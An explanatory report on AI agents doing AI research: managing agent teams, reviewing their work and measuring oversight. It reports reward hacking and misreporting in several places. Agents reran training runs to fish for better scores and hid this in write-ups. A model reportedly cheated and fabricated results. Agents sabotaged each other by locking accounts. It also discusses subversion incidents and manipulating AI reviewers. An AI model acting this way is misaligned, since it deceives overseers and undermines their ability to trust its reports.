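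Anthropic's April project had the same trouble. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher model. The researchers had worked hard to make the tests difficult to cheat, but none of them had predicted the tricks the agents found.

If the data filter task is stated as "find a filter that improves maths", an AI could satisfy it by keeping every page that contains a test question. A better statement would be "find a filter that raises the maths score of a model trained on a fixed amount of text, without lowering its other scores by more than they normally vary between runs, and without keeping any page that contains a test question". Only someone who has thought about leaked questions would include the last condition, so stating a problem well requires some of the same skill as designing an experiment.

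Choosing a problem also requires deciding what matters. Cheng and colleagues struggled to decide how to weigh an even workload against a faster algorithm. More computing can't settle that, because the answer depends on what the people running the system need.

In their survey of more than 30 systems researchers, finding and testing solutions took about 40% of research time, the same share as coding in the earlier example of Amdahl's law. Automating all of that work would make a project at most 1.67 times faster, unless coding agents also helped with other tasks, such as formulating the problem, building the simulator and writing the paper.

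Cheng and colleagues found that their approach works best when the change is small and self-contained, the score is reliable and each test takes little compute. Testing a data filter on small models roughly meets these conditions, but deciding whether to use a month's compute on a new architecture doesn't, because each test takes a lot of compute and the small trials may be misleading.

### Are new ideas the bottleneck?

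A common objection to forecasts of rapid progress is that choosing what to work on matters most, so agents that only carry out other people's plans won't change much. Anthropic answers that AI research seldom depends on great new ideas. Ideas like the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, which is the kind of work Claude does well.

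Anthropic argues that progress would keep speeding up even if Claude never acquired good taste. People would spend their time setting direction, which is a small share of the work, and Claude would do the rest. If setting direction for one project takes 5% of a researcher's time, or two hours of a 40-hour week, a researcher who did nothing else could direct 20 projects.

But the gain would be much smaller than twentyfold. The researcher would need 20 problems worth working on, and the twentieth is probably much less promising than the first. All 20 projects would have to share the available chips, and somebody would have to act on the results of each one. Anthropic doesn't report a measurement of how much time setting direction takes.

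But a gain can be large without being twentyfold, and some evidence supports Anthropic on this. METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before and guesses that AI accounts for most of the increase, even though people still set the direction. TasteVal also supports Anthropic, since the best models matched or beat the experts without inventing any new components.

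Those who think new ideas are the bottleneck can reply that this covers only a short period. Small improvements to current methods may run out, and the next large gain may then require another idea as important as the Transformer. Anthropic accepts that great research judgement might not come from just training larger models, but thinks progress is unlikely to stall. The experiments in this section lasted hours or days, so they can't show whether agents would find an idea that takes people years.

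The agents' preference for existing ideas is weaker evidence against them than it looks, because combining old ideas can produce something important. Si and colleagues found that about 78% of the ideas in their study combined pieces of the reference papers, and models also tended to reuse existing ideas in Epoch AI's test on its own work. But the Transformer was also largely a new arrangement of existing parts, including attention, its central one. To decide how many copies of each expert to run, one of the programs in Cheng and colleagues' study used an eighteenth-century method for dividing seats in the US Congress among the states.

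For now, the case for incremental progress is stronger. People who choose problems and leave most of the other work to agents can already make large gains. Their choices matter most when trials need a lot of computing, because a poor choice can use up a month of the company's chip time.

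## What does managing a team of AI agents take?

Managing AI agents is mostly deciding what they should do and making sure they know enough to do it. Knowing the subject seems to help more than working in software, though the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. A person's attention limits how many agents they can direct. AI systems can take over some of the coordination when the work can be split into separate parts and a program can check the results.

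### One project, step by step

Someone has to state the goal and how to measure success, split the project, supply context the agents lack, and limit what they can spend and do. While the agents run in parallel, someone has to combine their findings and stop unproductive work. In Anthropic's August project on ten kinds of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues settled nearly all of this before the agents started, so the steps are easy to see.

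One of the ten was hallucination. The goal was for a model answering from a document to claim only what the document supports. The researchers scored each method by the geometric mean of its results on the public tests. If a method closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero, so the agents couldn't do well by ignoring the hardest test. Before accepting a test, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers.

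Each kind of misbehaviour had its own team, and each agent in a team tried its own methods, so one agent's bad method couldn't spoil the others' work. Programming projects are harder to split, because two agents may edit the same file. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly run several agents at once. Eleven of them divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

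Next, the agents needed context. Four other agents surveyed the published research and wrote up each method as a recipe. A briefing then listed every test, the model's current score on it and a hint about what would raise it. When Chen and colleagues left out the survey in a run on sycophancy, the best method closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. Taking away internet access made no detectable difference. They tried each change only once, so these results are only suggestive.

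A company's researchers also know things that aren't in any survey. Suppose last spring's test of the forum-thread filter failed because of a faulty grading script, and nobody wrote that down. An agent that finds the old scores will probably conclude that forum threads don't help. Seven of the people Long and colleagues interviewed keep files of decisions and results, which they can read themselves or give to the next agent.

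Besides limiting the agents' computing, the researchers banned them from using test questions or training data from a stronger model. Another Claude model read the agents' code and rejected any that broke these rules. The researchers protected the final test files with permissions rather than rules, so the agents' user account could not open them.

The agents posted each result and its code to a shared forum, and a leaderboard ranked the methods. Each attempt began in a fresh session, with a file listing what that agent had already tried. In the one run without the forum, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% in a run with it. Work ended at 48 hours, or earlier if scores stopped improving. The researchers then chose the leading method that did best on the unseen test, because the top score on the leaderboard is partly luck.

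Everyday research is rarely this tidy. A researcher may realize halfway through that the goal was wrong. At OpenAI, people had to step in during more than half of the successful long tasks.

### Is it better to know the subject or to know how to code?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest study of what people contribute to this work, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

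A Claude model read each transcript and rated the person's expertise at that task on a five-point scale. It looked at how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. For example, a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used that language counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong.

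Other classifiers judged whether the session had succeeded. The strictest measure, verified success, also required solid evidence, such as passing tests or the person saying the result was right. The table compares sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
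| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be nearly as useful as mastery. Claude also took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert, compared with about five per instruction from a novice.

A person's profession mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. On the looser measure of success, the rates were 89% and 88%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers on verified success. Anthropic suggests that their management skills may carry over to working with agents. It also suggests that managers may be more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied, which counts as evidence of success.

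Anthropic's study supports the claim that people without software jobs can direct coding agents nearly as well as people with them. Anthropic goes further and concludes that command of a subject matters more than the ability to write code. But the study classifies people by job, so a biologist who has programmed for ten years counts as a non-programmer. When the task is to change a large program, the expertise rating also includes knowledge of that program, which is partly coding skill.

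The measured gap between novices and experts may also be too large, because the classifiers rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. If Claude misunderstands a reasonable request and the session goes badly, the person may look like a novice. Comparing similar tasks doesn't remove this problem. The typical session had only about four instructions, so the findings apply more to directing one agent than to running a team for a week.

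Still, knowledge of the subject would plausibly help. A researcher who knows that test questions leak into web text will ask the agent to check the forum threads for them, while someone who only knows how to program might ask for a faster filter.

### How many agents can one person direct?

Even an expert can usually think about only one agent's problem at a time. Researchers who studied people controlling several robots worked out a simple limit, called fan-out:

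number of agents = unattended time / attention time + 1

The number of agents one person can manage depends on how long each agent can work usefully by itself (unattended time) and how long the person then has to spend on it (attention time). If each agent runs for 40 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can manage 40/5 + 1, or 9 agents. While the first agent runs, the person can give five minutes to each of the other eight, and by then the first one needs attention again.

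The formula comes, in an equivalent form, from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe the result as an ideal upper bound. This bound assumes that the machines are alike and independent, that they need help one at a time, and that the person notices immediately. It also leaves no time for rest, since nine agents would take up all 45 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below 70% would mean managing at most six agents.

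Switching between tasks lowers the limit further. Suppose the five minutes cover reading the agent's question and answering it, but the person first needs three minutes to remember what that agent was doing. Attention time is then eight minutes, and the limit is 40/8 + 1, or 6. Cummings and Mitchell also count the time a machine spends waiting because the person is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help:

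number of agents = unattended time / (attention time + waiting time) + 1

With two minutes of waiting, the limit falls to 40/10 + 1, or 5. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting in a simulation of people supervising drones, the predicted limit dropped by up to 67%, mainly because people failed to notice that a drone needed attention.

Developers have the same trouble with coding agents. One told Long and colleagues that they "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot", and others discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer. Most people ran two to four agents at once, and three was the most common number. But according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), users at the company's 99th percentile regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June. That would be seven or eight agents throughout an eight-hour day, though some of the work may have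 run overnight.

Attention time also changes with the number of agents. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) had people direct simulated robots through mazes. People kept an average of about 1.5 robots active with the simplest type and about 5.1 with the smartest. The calculated effort per robot was about the same, as the formula predicts. But when Olsen and Wood slowed one type of robot, so that people handled four at a time instead of two, the effort per robot rose by about 40%. They attribute this to the extra monitoring and switching.

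Slowing the robots down raised fan-out without making anyone more productive, and the same can happen with coding agents. In the example, each agent needs five minutes of the person's time, so the person can deal with 12 an hour. If the agents run for 20 minutes instead of 40, the limit falls from nine agents to five, but the person still starts 12 tasks an hour. The number of agents someone runs is a poor measure of how much they get done. They get more done if each task achieves more or needs less of their time.

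Better instructions can help with both, but they take time to write. If a researcher spends 30 minutes on a specification that lets an agent work for two hours, the limit is 120/30 + 1, or 5 agents. More than three agents would also be useless if the project has only three separate tasks.

Software can make it easier to switch between agents. Long and colleagues built a tool that plans which tasks can run together, summarizes each agent's work and flags any agent that needs an answer. They tested it with 16 developers, who had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks. With the tool, the developers finished 63% more tasks per minute and ran an average of 3.25 agents at their peak, compared with 2.31 without it. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The test also didn't require them to review or merge code, which would have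 taken up much of their attention in a real project.

### How agents differ from employees

A manager can usually expect people to approach a problem differently from one another, but copies of the same model often approach it in similar ways. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a project the same name. When Anthropic asked another group of agents to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those working on similar projects ran into similar failures.

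Ten agents who agree may therefore provide much less evidence than ten people who agree. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to use a small pilot to estimate how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence and whether adding more would help. A manager can also give the agents different starting points, which made a large difference in Anthropic's April project. But in August, giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't help.

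Agents can also react badly to contradictory orders. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began sabotaging their work, for example by locking their accounts. Most employees would presumably have asked their manager about the conflict. The newest model tested, Claude Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98% of its runs, but a person directing older models would have to catch such a conflict before the agents start work.

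In other ways, agents fail much as people do. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options after giving each agent some facts that the others lacked. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Human groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows, so collecting the facts in one place helps both kinds of group.

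The biggest practical difference between managing agents and managing people may be cost. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4. A manager can have five agents try the same problem and throw away four of the results. Doing that with people would be wasteful and probably bad for morale.

### Can an AI system do the managing?

If an AI coordinator could handle four out of five cases where an agent needs help, a person who can direct nine agents could direct 45. Whether this works depends heavily on the task.

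*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, giving each the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Dividing that work meant no agent could see the whole plan.

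A coordinator also helped contain mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured a 17.2-fold growth in errors when agents worked separately and a 4.4-fold growth when a coordinator checked their work. But when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, adding others tended to make the results worse. Teams may therefore become less useful as models improve, at least when the computing budget is fixed.

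The coordinator's ability seems to matter more than the ability of the agents it manages. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model? (2026)*, a small model that reasoned before giving instructions scored about 23 on a test of general assistants. The score hardly changed when the models doing the work were almost 20 times larger. All of these models were small, so the result may not hold for the ones AI companies use.

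When Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, just naming one agent as chief executive made little difference. As the teams grew, a smaller share of the agents' changes made it into the shared program. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts, but only by rarely working on the same files. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

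A shared plan has worked better. In 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic reports that a researcher gave only occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), duplicated each other's work. The agents succeeded after switching to a platform that recorded how the theorems depended on each other, so each agent could see what to prove next.

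Using a team of agents mainly saved time. The agents produced about six billion tokens. At the 34 to 47 tokens a second that Long and colleagues cite as typical for coding agents, a single agent would have needed four to six years.

This project suited a team of agents unusually well. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, the proof divides into thousands of smaller statements, and a program can check whether each step is valid. People had also designed the platform that kept the agents organized. The data-filter project has no program that can check each step, and the result of one experiment may change which experiment should come next.

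Agents can organize some work themselves. According to Anthropic, after Claude found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, it had other agents review its proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. Claude already understood the problem and had a clear question for each agent.

Handing over coordination may also change how the agents behave. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* compares teams with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams' solutions served the business goal better but were less aligned with how people want AI systems to behave, even though each agent ran on an aligned model. A person who deals only with the coordinator could easily miss this, because the team's work would look better than a single agent's.

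## Can people still check work they did not do?

People can still check much of what agents do, but not by reading all of it. Checking works best when a program or a new experiment can settle the question, and worst when the agent's report omits the problem.

### Three ways to be wrong

Suppose an agent works on the forum-thread filter overnight. By morning it has written 3,000 lines of code, completed 40 training runs and produced a two-page report concluding that the new filter raises maths scores by 1.5 points. The researcher has to check whether the code runs correctly, whether the experiment tests that conclusion, and whether the results support it.

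The code is the easiest to check, because programs can do part of the work. The researcher can give the filter a page of known spam and a page of good maths and see which it keeps. But tests only cover cases that somebody thought of, and here the agent probably wrote the tests too. Kong, Sun and colleagues warn in *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for research, that generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. For example, the filter might look for duplicates by comparing titles instead of text, and throw out thousands of different threads called "Help with homework" without crashing.

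An experiment can also measure the wrong thing even when its code has no bugs. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the ARC reasoning benchmark with the official test software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions too. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the older material instead, the score rose to 38.3%. No error message would have revealed the problem, so somebody had to ask what the model could remember.

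To check the conclusion, the researcher needs to know about all 40 runs, including those the report doesn't mention. Suppose each run tests a different change to the filter, and none of the changes has any effect. If the agent counts a result as real when chance would produce it only 5% of the time, then on average two of the 40 changes will pass. A report that describes only those two could be accurate in every sentence, even though both results are due to chance.

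A researcher who had designed the comparison would already know most of what to check, such as whether both models trained on the same amount of text. Someone who receives the finished comparison has to realize that this matters and then find the line of code that sets it. That is manageable for one experiment a week, but at 40 a night, most of the settings will go unread.

### The queue for review

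Engineers at Anthropic merge about eight times as much code as they did in 2024. If an engineer spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024, reviewing eight times as much with the same care would take the whole working day. Lines of code overstate how much there is to understand, but even a threefold increase would take three hours a day.

The same thing is happening outside AI companies. In 2025, developers saved about a billion sets of changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026 they were saving 275 million a week, a pace of about 14 billion a year. In *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Hale (2026) also calls review the next bottleneck.

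Delays become serious before reviewers run out of time. If changes arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard formula gives the average time from submission to approval:

time = 1 / (changes reviewers can handle per day − changes that arrive per day)

A team that can review 10 changes a day takes about a fifth of a day to approve each one if it receives 5 a day, half a day if it receives 8, and two days if it receives 9.5. Above 10, the queue grows until someone stops submitting changes or starts reading less closely. People under deadlines will probably read less closely, and their approvals will look the same as before.

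Research papers take even longer to check. Kong and colleagues describe an automated system called FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or nine and a half days. If one expert needs a working day to check each paper properly, checking them all would take almost five months. Their survey finds that at every stage of research, AI often produces plausible work faster than it can show that the work is correct.

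### A third of the bugs

The obvious answer is to have AI review the work, and there is good evidence that this helps with code. Anthropic examined past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, and found that if its automated Claude reviewer had read every change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind those incidents before they reached users.

A reviewer that finds a third of the bugs that some very good engineers missed is well worth having. But Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. If it flagged 50 harmless lines for every real bug, engineers would soon stop reading its comments.

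Catching a third of the bugs is also not enough to make up for the extra code. Suppose 100 bugs a month used to reach human reviewers, who caught 80 and missed 20. With eight times as much code and the same rate of bugs, 800 now reach them. Even if they still catch 80%, they miss 160. An automated reviewer that catches a third of those leaves about 107, more than five times as many as before. It would have to catch seven out of eight to bring the number back to 20.

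The analysis also covers only bugs that caused an incident, so somebody noticed them. A research mistake may never cause one. If the filter's maths score is wrong, the model still trains, the website stays up, and the company may keep a useless filter.

### Work that Epoch AI would not accept

Judging a whole piece of research is harder than finding a bug. Epoch AI has tested how well models do Epoch's own work, which includes research, and how well they judge that work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks.

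Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round of the test in October, which had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

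Epoch grades the work by hand against a list of what it would expect from an employee. A model's score is the share of those items its work satisfies. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models analyzed a data centre to the standard Epoch expects of a contractor.

An agent that scores 82% saves the reviewer less than 82% of the work. Suppose the list for a report on the data filter has 20 items and the agent gets 16 right. The reviewer doesn't know which four are wrong, so has to check all 20. Raising the score from 65% to 82% roughly halves the number of mistakes to fix but hardly shortens the checking. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a person still has to find and fix each mistake, and that the items a model gets right may be the easy ones.

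Across the research tasks in the November test, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. In October, GPT-6 Astra had made a more basic mistake. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The code ran as written and the 22% was correct, so to catch the mistake a reviewer would have had to notice that the token limit had caused the failures.

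The complete failure partly reflects how Epoch chooses its tasks. By October it had removed a simple chart-making task, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try and Epoch had begun to automate that work. A test that drops the tasks models can do will always make them look incapable. Epoch also set its own standard, and another employer might have accepted some of the work. Still, the test is good evidence that the best models can't yet take over these jobs without someone checking the results.

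The most important finding for automated review is that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A company that used one of them to choose between an agent's report and a researcher's could end up with the worse report.

### Fishing for a better score

The mistakes described so far could all have been honest, but agents also sometimes get a good score by means the task doesn't allow. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent pursues whatever earns the reward, even if the person who set the task wanted something else.

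Epoch AI found a clear example in InnovationEval, a test of whether agents can discover a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The models had to match a recent human paper's improvement on a strong existing method without having seen the paper.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the paper's gain. Judged generously, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for training time and excluded gains from changes the rules did not allow, 15% was left. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, although its write-up reported one.

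Both agents had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one came out well. If scores for the same recipe vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. An agent that compares its best run with a typical run of the old method will therefore appear to have gained about 1.5 points without improving the method.

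The transcripts show that both agents recognized this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. Owen and Bye aren't sure whether the agents were deliberately cheating, confused or just behaving incoherently.

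Careful researchers also repeat runs, as the best human experts did in TasteVal, so a rule against repeated runs would ban good practice along with bad. Repeated runs are a problem when the researcher reports only the best one instead of all of them, and a reviewer can't tell that from a list of jobs.

The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were, without saying anything strictly false. They described in detail mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. A reviewer who only checked whether each sentence was true could have approved them. Epoch's researchers also had to look for what was missing, and Owen and Bye think the need for such careful checking reduces the value of using AI for research.

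METR had a similar problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June. According to METR (2026), the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that the time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual rule. It adds that OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in the model's documentation.

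The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting misaligned behaviour, but warned that future models might hide it better. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the reassurance.

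A monitor can enforce rules against known tricks, but agents keep finding new ones, as they did in Anthropic's April project. So someone has to look at a winning method and ask whether the score still measures the goal. For the data filter, this might mean reading 50 of the pages that only the new filter keeps. If most are worked solutions, the maths score probably measures what the researcher hoped it would, but if they are answer keys, the model may just have memorized the answers.

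An AI system can help with that reading, but it needs to be told what the score was meant to measure. The researcher wanted a model that is better at maths in general, but may never have put that in the agent's instructions.

### How could anyone measure oversight?

Companies could find out whether they are losing the ability to check their agents' work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing work for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets.

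Agents can make oversight both harder and easier. They produce more work, so there is more to check, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. A company may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work themselves. But agents leave extensive logs, which people seldom do, and a company can monitor agents continuously in a way no employee would accept. Agents also free up researchers' time, which could go into oversight, although Chan and colleagues note that it might go into making models more capable instead.

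One paper proposes 14 measures of automation and its effects, and recommends that companies start with five of them to track oversight. The last column of the table gives one way each measure could mislead.

| Measure | What it would track | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How much companies rely on AI for decisions such as starting a large training run | Someone who approves whatever the agent recommends still appears to be deciding |
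| Researcher time allocation | How much time people spend on tasks such as review | An hour of review may involve very little understanding |
| AI permission lists | What agents may do, and where they need approval | People may approve requests without reading them |
| AI subversion incidents | Cases in which AI systems undermine the controls on them | The number can fall because detection gets worse |
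| Oversight retrospectives | How often errors get past review | Some errors never come to light |

Chan and colleagues consider the first three the easiest to start with and retrospectives the most work, but retrospectives come closest to measuring whether review works. Anthropic's study of old incidents, a limited example, examined what an automated reviewer would have caught. The same records could also show which errors human reviewers missed and why.

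The measures are more useful together. If AI has a growing role in important decisions while more defects turn up in its work, the company has a much bigger problem than either trend alone would suggest. Chan and colleagues also want governments to set up confidential reporting for some measures, including subversion incidents, since companies have little reason to publish them.

### Checking without reading everything

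People can learn a lot from checking a random sample of an agent's work if the errors they are looking for are common. If a fraction p of the pieces contain a serious error, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen pieces is (1 − p)^n. A researcher who reads 50 pieces and finds no error can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 6%. Reading 300 without finding an error lowers that limit to about 1%.

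Random sampling is nearly useless for finding rare events. In August, Anthropic's automated system blocked about one agent action in 47,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one of these, a person would have to read about 141,000 randomly chosen actions. People can only find such cases if software picks out the suspicious ones first, so they depend on how well the software selects. Even then, people at Anthropic read only a tiny share of the transcripts that its software flags.

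People can replicate a result while reading very little of the agent's work. If the agent's best filter really adds 1.5 points, it should do so again in new runs that the agent can't pick from, whereas a gain that came from taking the best of ten runs will disappear on average. This check would have exposed much of the inflation in InnovationEval.

Agents can do much of the replication. Anthropic points to CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI system has to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost solved the test 15 months later. But rerunning the same code repeats its mistakes, so a grading script that marks fractions as wrong will do so every time.

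A stricter check is to give a second agent the description of the method but not the code, and have it write its own program. If the two programs produce different results, at least one of them doesn't do what the report says. Matching results are only moderate evidence that both are right, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. A different company's model would probably be a better second agent.

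People can also write tests that the agents never see, as in Anthropic's August project. They can also record their predictions in advance. CRUX is an evaluation project at Princeton whose coauthors have done this, according to MINT Research. A researcher who wrote down that the filter should help most with long problems will be less easily impressed by an unexpected gain on short ones.

All of these checks get much more expensive as experiments get larger. Replicating a ten-minute trial costs almost nothing, but no company will repeat a main training run of several months to see whether a filter helped. For the biggest decisions, people have to rely on smaller trials and on logs they can't read in full.

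### Who checks the AI reviewers?

Nobody can read millions of agent actions, so people will rely on AI reviewers for at least part of the checking. How far people can trust these reviewers depends on what the reviewers can see. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research? (2026)* examined papers written by agents and concluded that an automated reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, can't be trusted on its own. Reviews that also inspected the material behind the papers revealed three kinds of failure.

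AI reviewers can also be too lenient, and Kong and colleagues warn that authors can manipulate them. The risk is greater when an agent revises its work to raise the reviewer's score. One system in their survey ran more than 20 experiments overnight, removed claims it couldn't support, and raised its draft's review score from 5.0 to 7.5. Removing those claims improved the draft, but some of the increase could come from tailoring it to that reviewer's scoring, so a reviewer that took no part in the revisions should judge the final draft.

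Models don't inevitably show the preference for their own work that Epoch found. The Claude model that compared Claude's suggestions with researchers' strong decisions usually preferred the researchers' choices, probably in part because it could see how those choices had turned out. Giving reviewers test results as well as two reports to compare may therefore matter more than telling them to be impartial.

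An AI company could also test its human and AI reviewers by planting errors in its agents' work and counting how many they find. Confluence (2026) describes a similar experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and a team from Boston Consulting Group, in which people had 20 minutes to review five documents containing known errors. If a company's reviewers find 15 out of 20 planted errors, they are probably missing about a quarter of similar errors. They may miss a larger share of real errors, because errors that someone thought to plant are probably easier to spot than those nobody expected.

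## When does human intervention make the results worse?

In the *AI 2027* scenario (2025), most of the people at a fictional AI company "can't usefully contribute anymore" by June 2027. Some of them haven't noticed and "harmfully micromanage their AI teams." The best researchers no longer write code, but they still add value because the models have trouble matching some of their research taste and planning ability. Even so, many of their ideas are useless, and the AIs reply with a report showing that they tested the idea in depth three weeks earlier and found it unpromising.

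This is a forecast, and June 2027 is still six months away. The forecasters wrote in April 2025 that they were much less sure about anything after 2026. Three months later they pushed back their median date for an AI that can replace the best human coders by a year and a half. Despite the line about micromanagement, removing all the humans that month in the scenario would halve the speed of research, so the people who help must outweigh those who get in the way.

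Micromanagement is frequent or detailed intervention in work that the agent would do as well or better alone. OpenAI's researchers stepped in during more than half of their agents' successful long tasks, but nobody has published how many of those interventions helped. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that people do the most harm when they overrule a system that is better than they are at making the decision. Specific guidance at a few important points usually seems to help.

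### How a correction can backfire

A researcher can make the results worse by replacing an agent's choice with a worse one. Suppose an agent is testing versions of the forum-thread filter and proposes training on the old filter's text twice more, to see how much the maths score varies by chance. An impatient researcher tells it to move on to the next version instead.

An intervention can also do harm without changing any decision. If the agent needs approval before each of ten half-hour training runs, and the researcher takes 45 minutes on average to answer, the work takes twelve and a half hours instead of five, even if the researcher approves every run.

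Instructions can narrow the search too. An agent told to keep only threads with numbered solutions won't test whether rambling ones are more useful. A researcher who spends the morning correcting the agent's variable names also has less attention left to check whether test answers have leaked into the training text.

### The break-even rule

A simple rule covers the first kind of harm:

change in success = share of decisions overridden × (person's accuracy − agent's accuracy)

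Human intervention lowers the success rate when people are right less often than the agent would have been on the decisions they override. If people override 60 of an agent's 200 decisions (30%), they might get 27 of those right (45%) where the agent would have got 36 right (60%). That is nine fewer correct decisions out of 200, so the overall success rate falls by 4.5 percentage points.

Human intervention makes the results worse when people are less accurate than the agent on the decisions they override. Their accuracy on other decisions doesn't matter, so someone who is less accurate than the agent overall can still improve the results. Suppose the agent is right on 80% of all decisions and the researcher would be right on only 60%. The researcher overrides one decision in ten, all involving a faulty grading script they have seen before. They are right on 70% of these, while the agent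 would have been right on 30%, so overall accuracy rises from 80% to 84%.

When a person and an agent disagree on a yes-or-no decision, one of them is right, so overriding the agent helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases the person picks. If the agent is right 90% of the time, the person has to find the small set of decisions on which it is usually wrong, which is hard to do in advance. In Anthropic's test on its researchers' own sessions, telling the good decisions from the detours required hindsight.

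The rule leaves out delay. Suppose an agent working alone runs 20 experiments a day and one in ten produces a useful result, for a total of two. If a researcher has to approve each experiment, the hit rate doubles to one in five, but only eight experiments run, so the average falls to 1.6 useful results a day. If chips are the bottleneck and other work can use them during the wait, the delay does much less harm.

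### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments by researchers in other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, on tasks ranging from classifying images to writing code.

The pooled measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Positive numbers in the table mean the combination did better.

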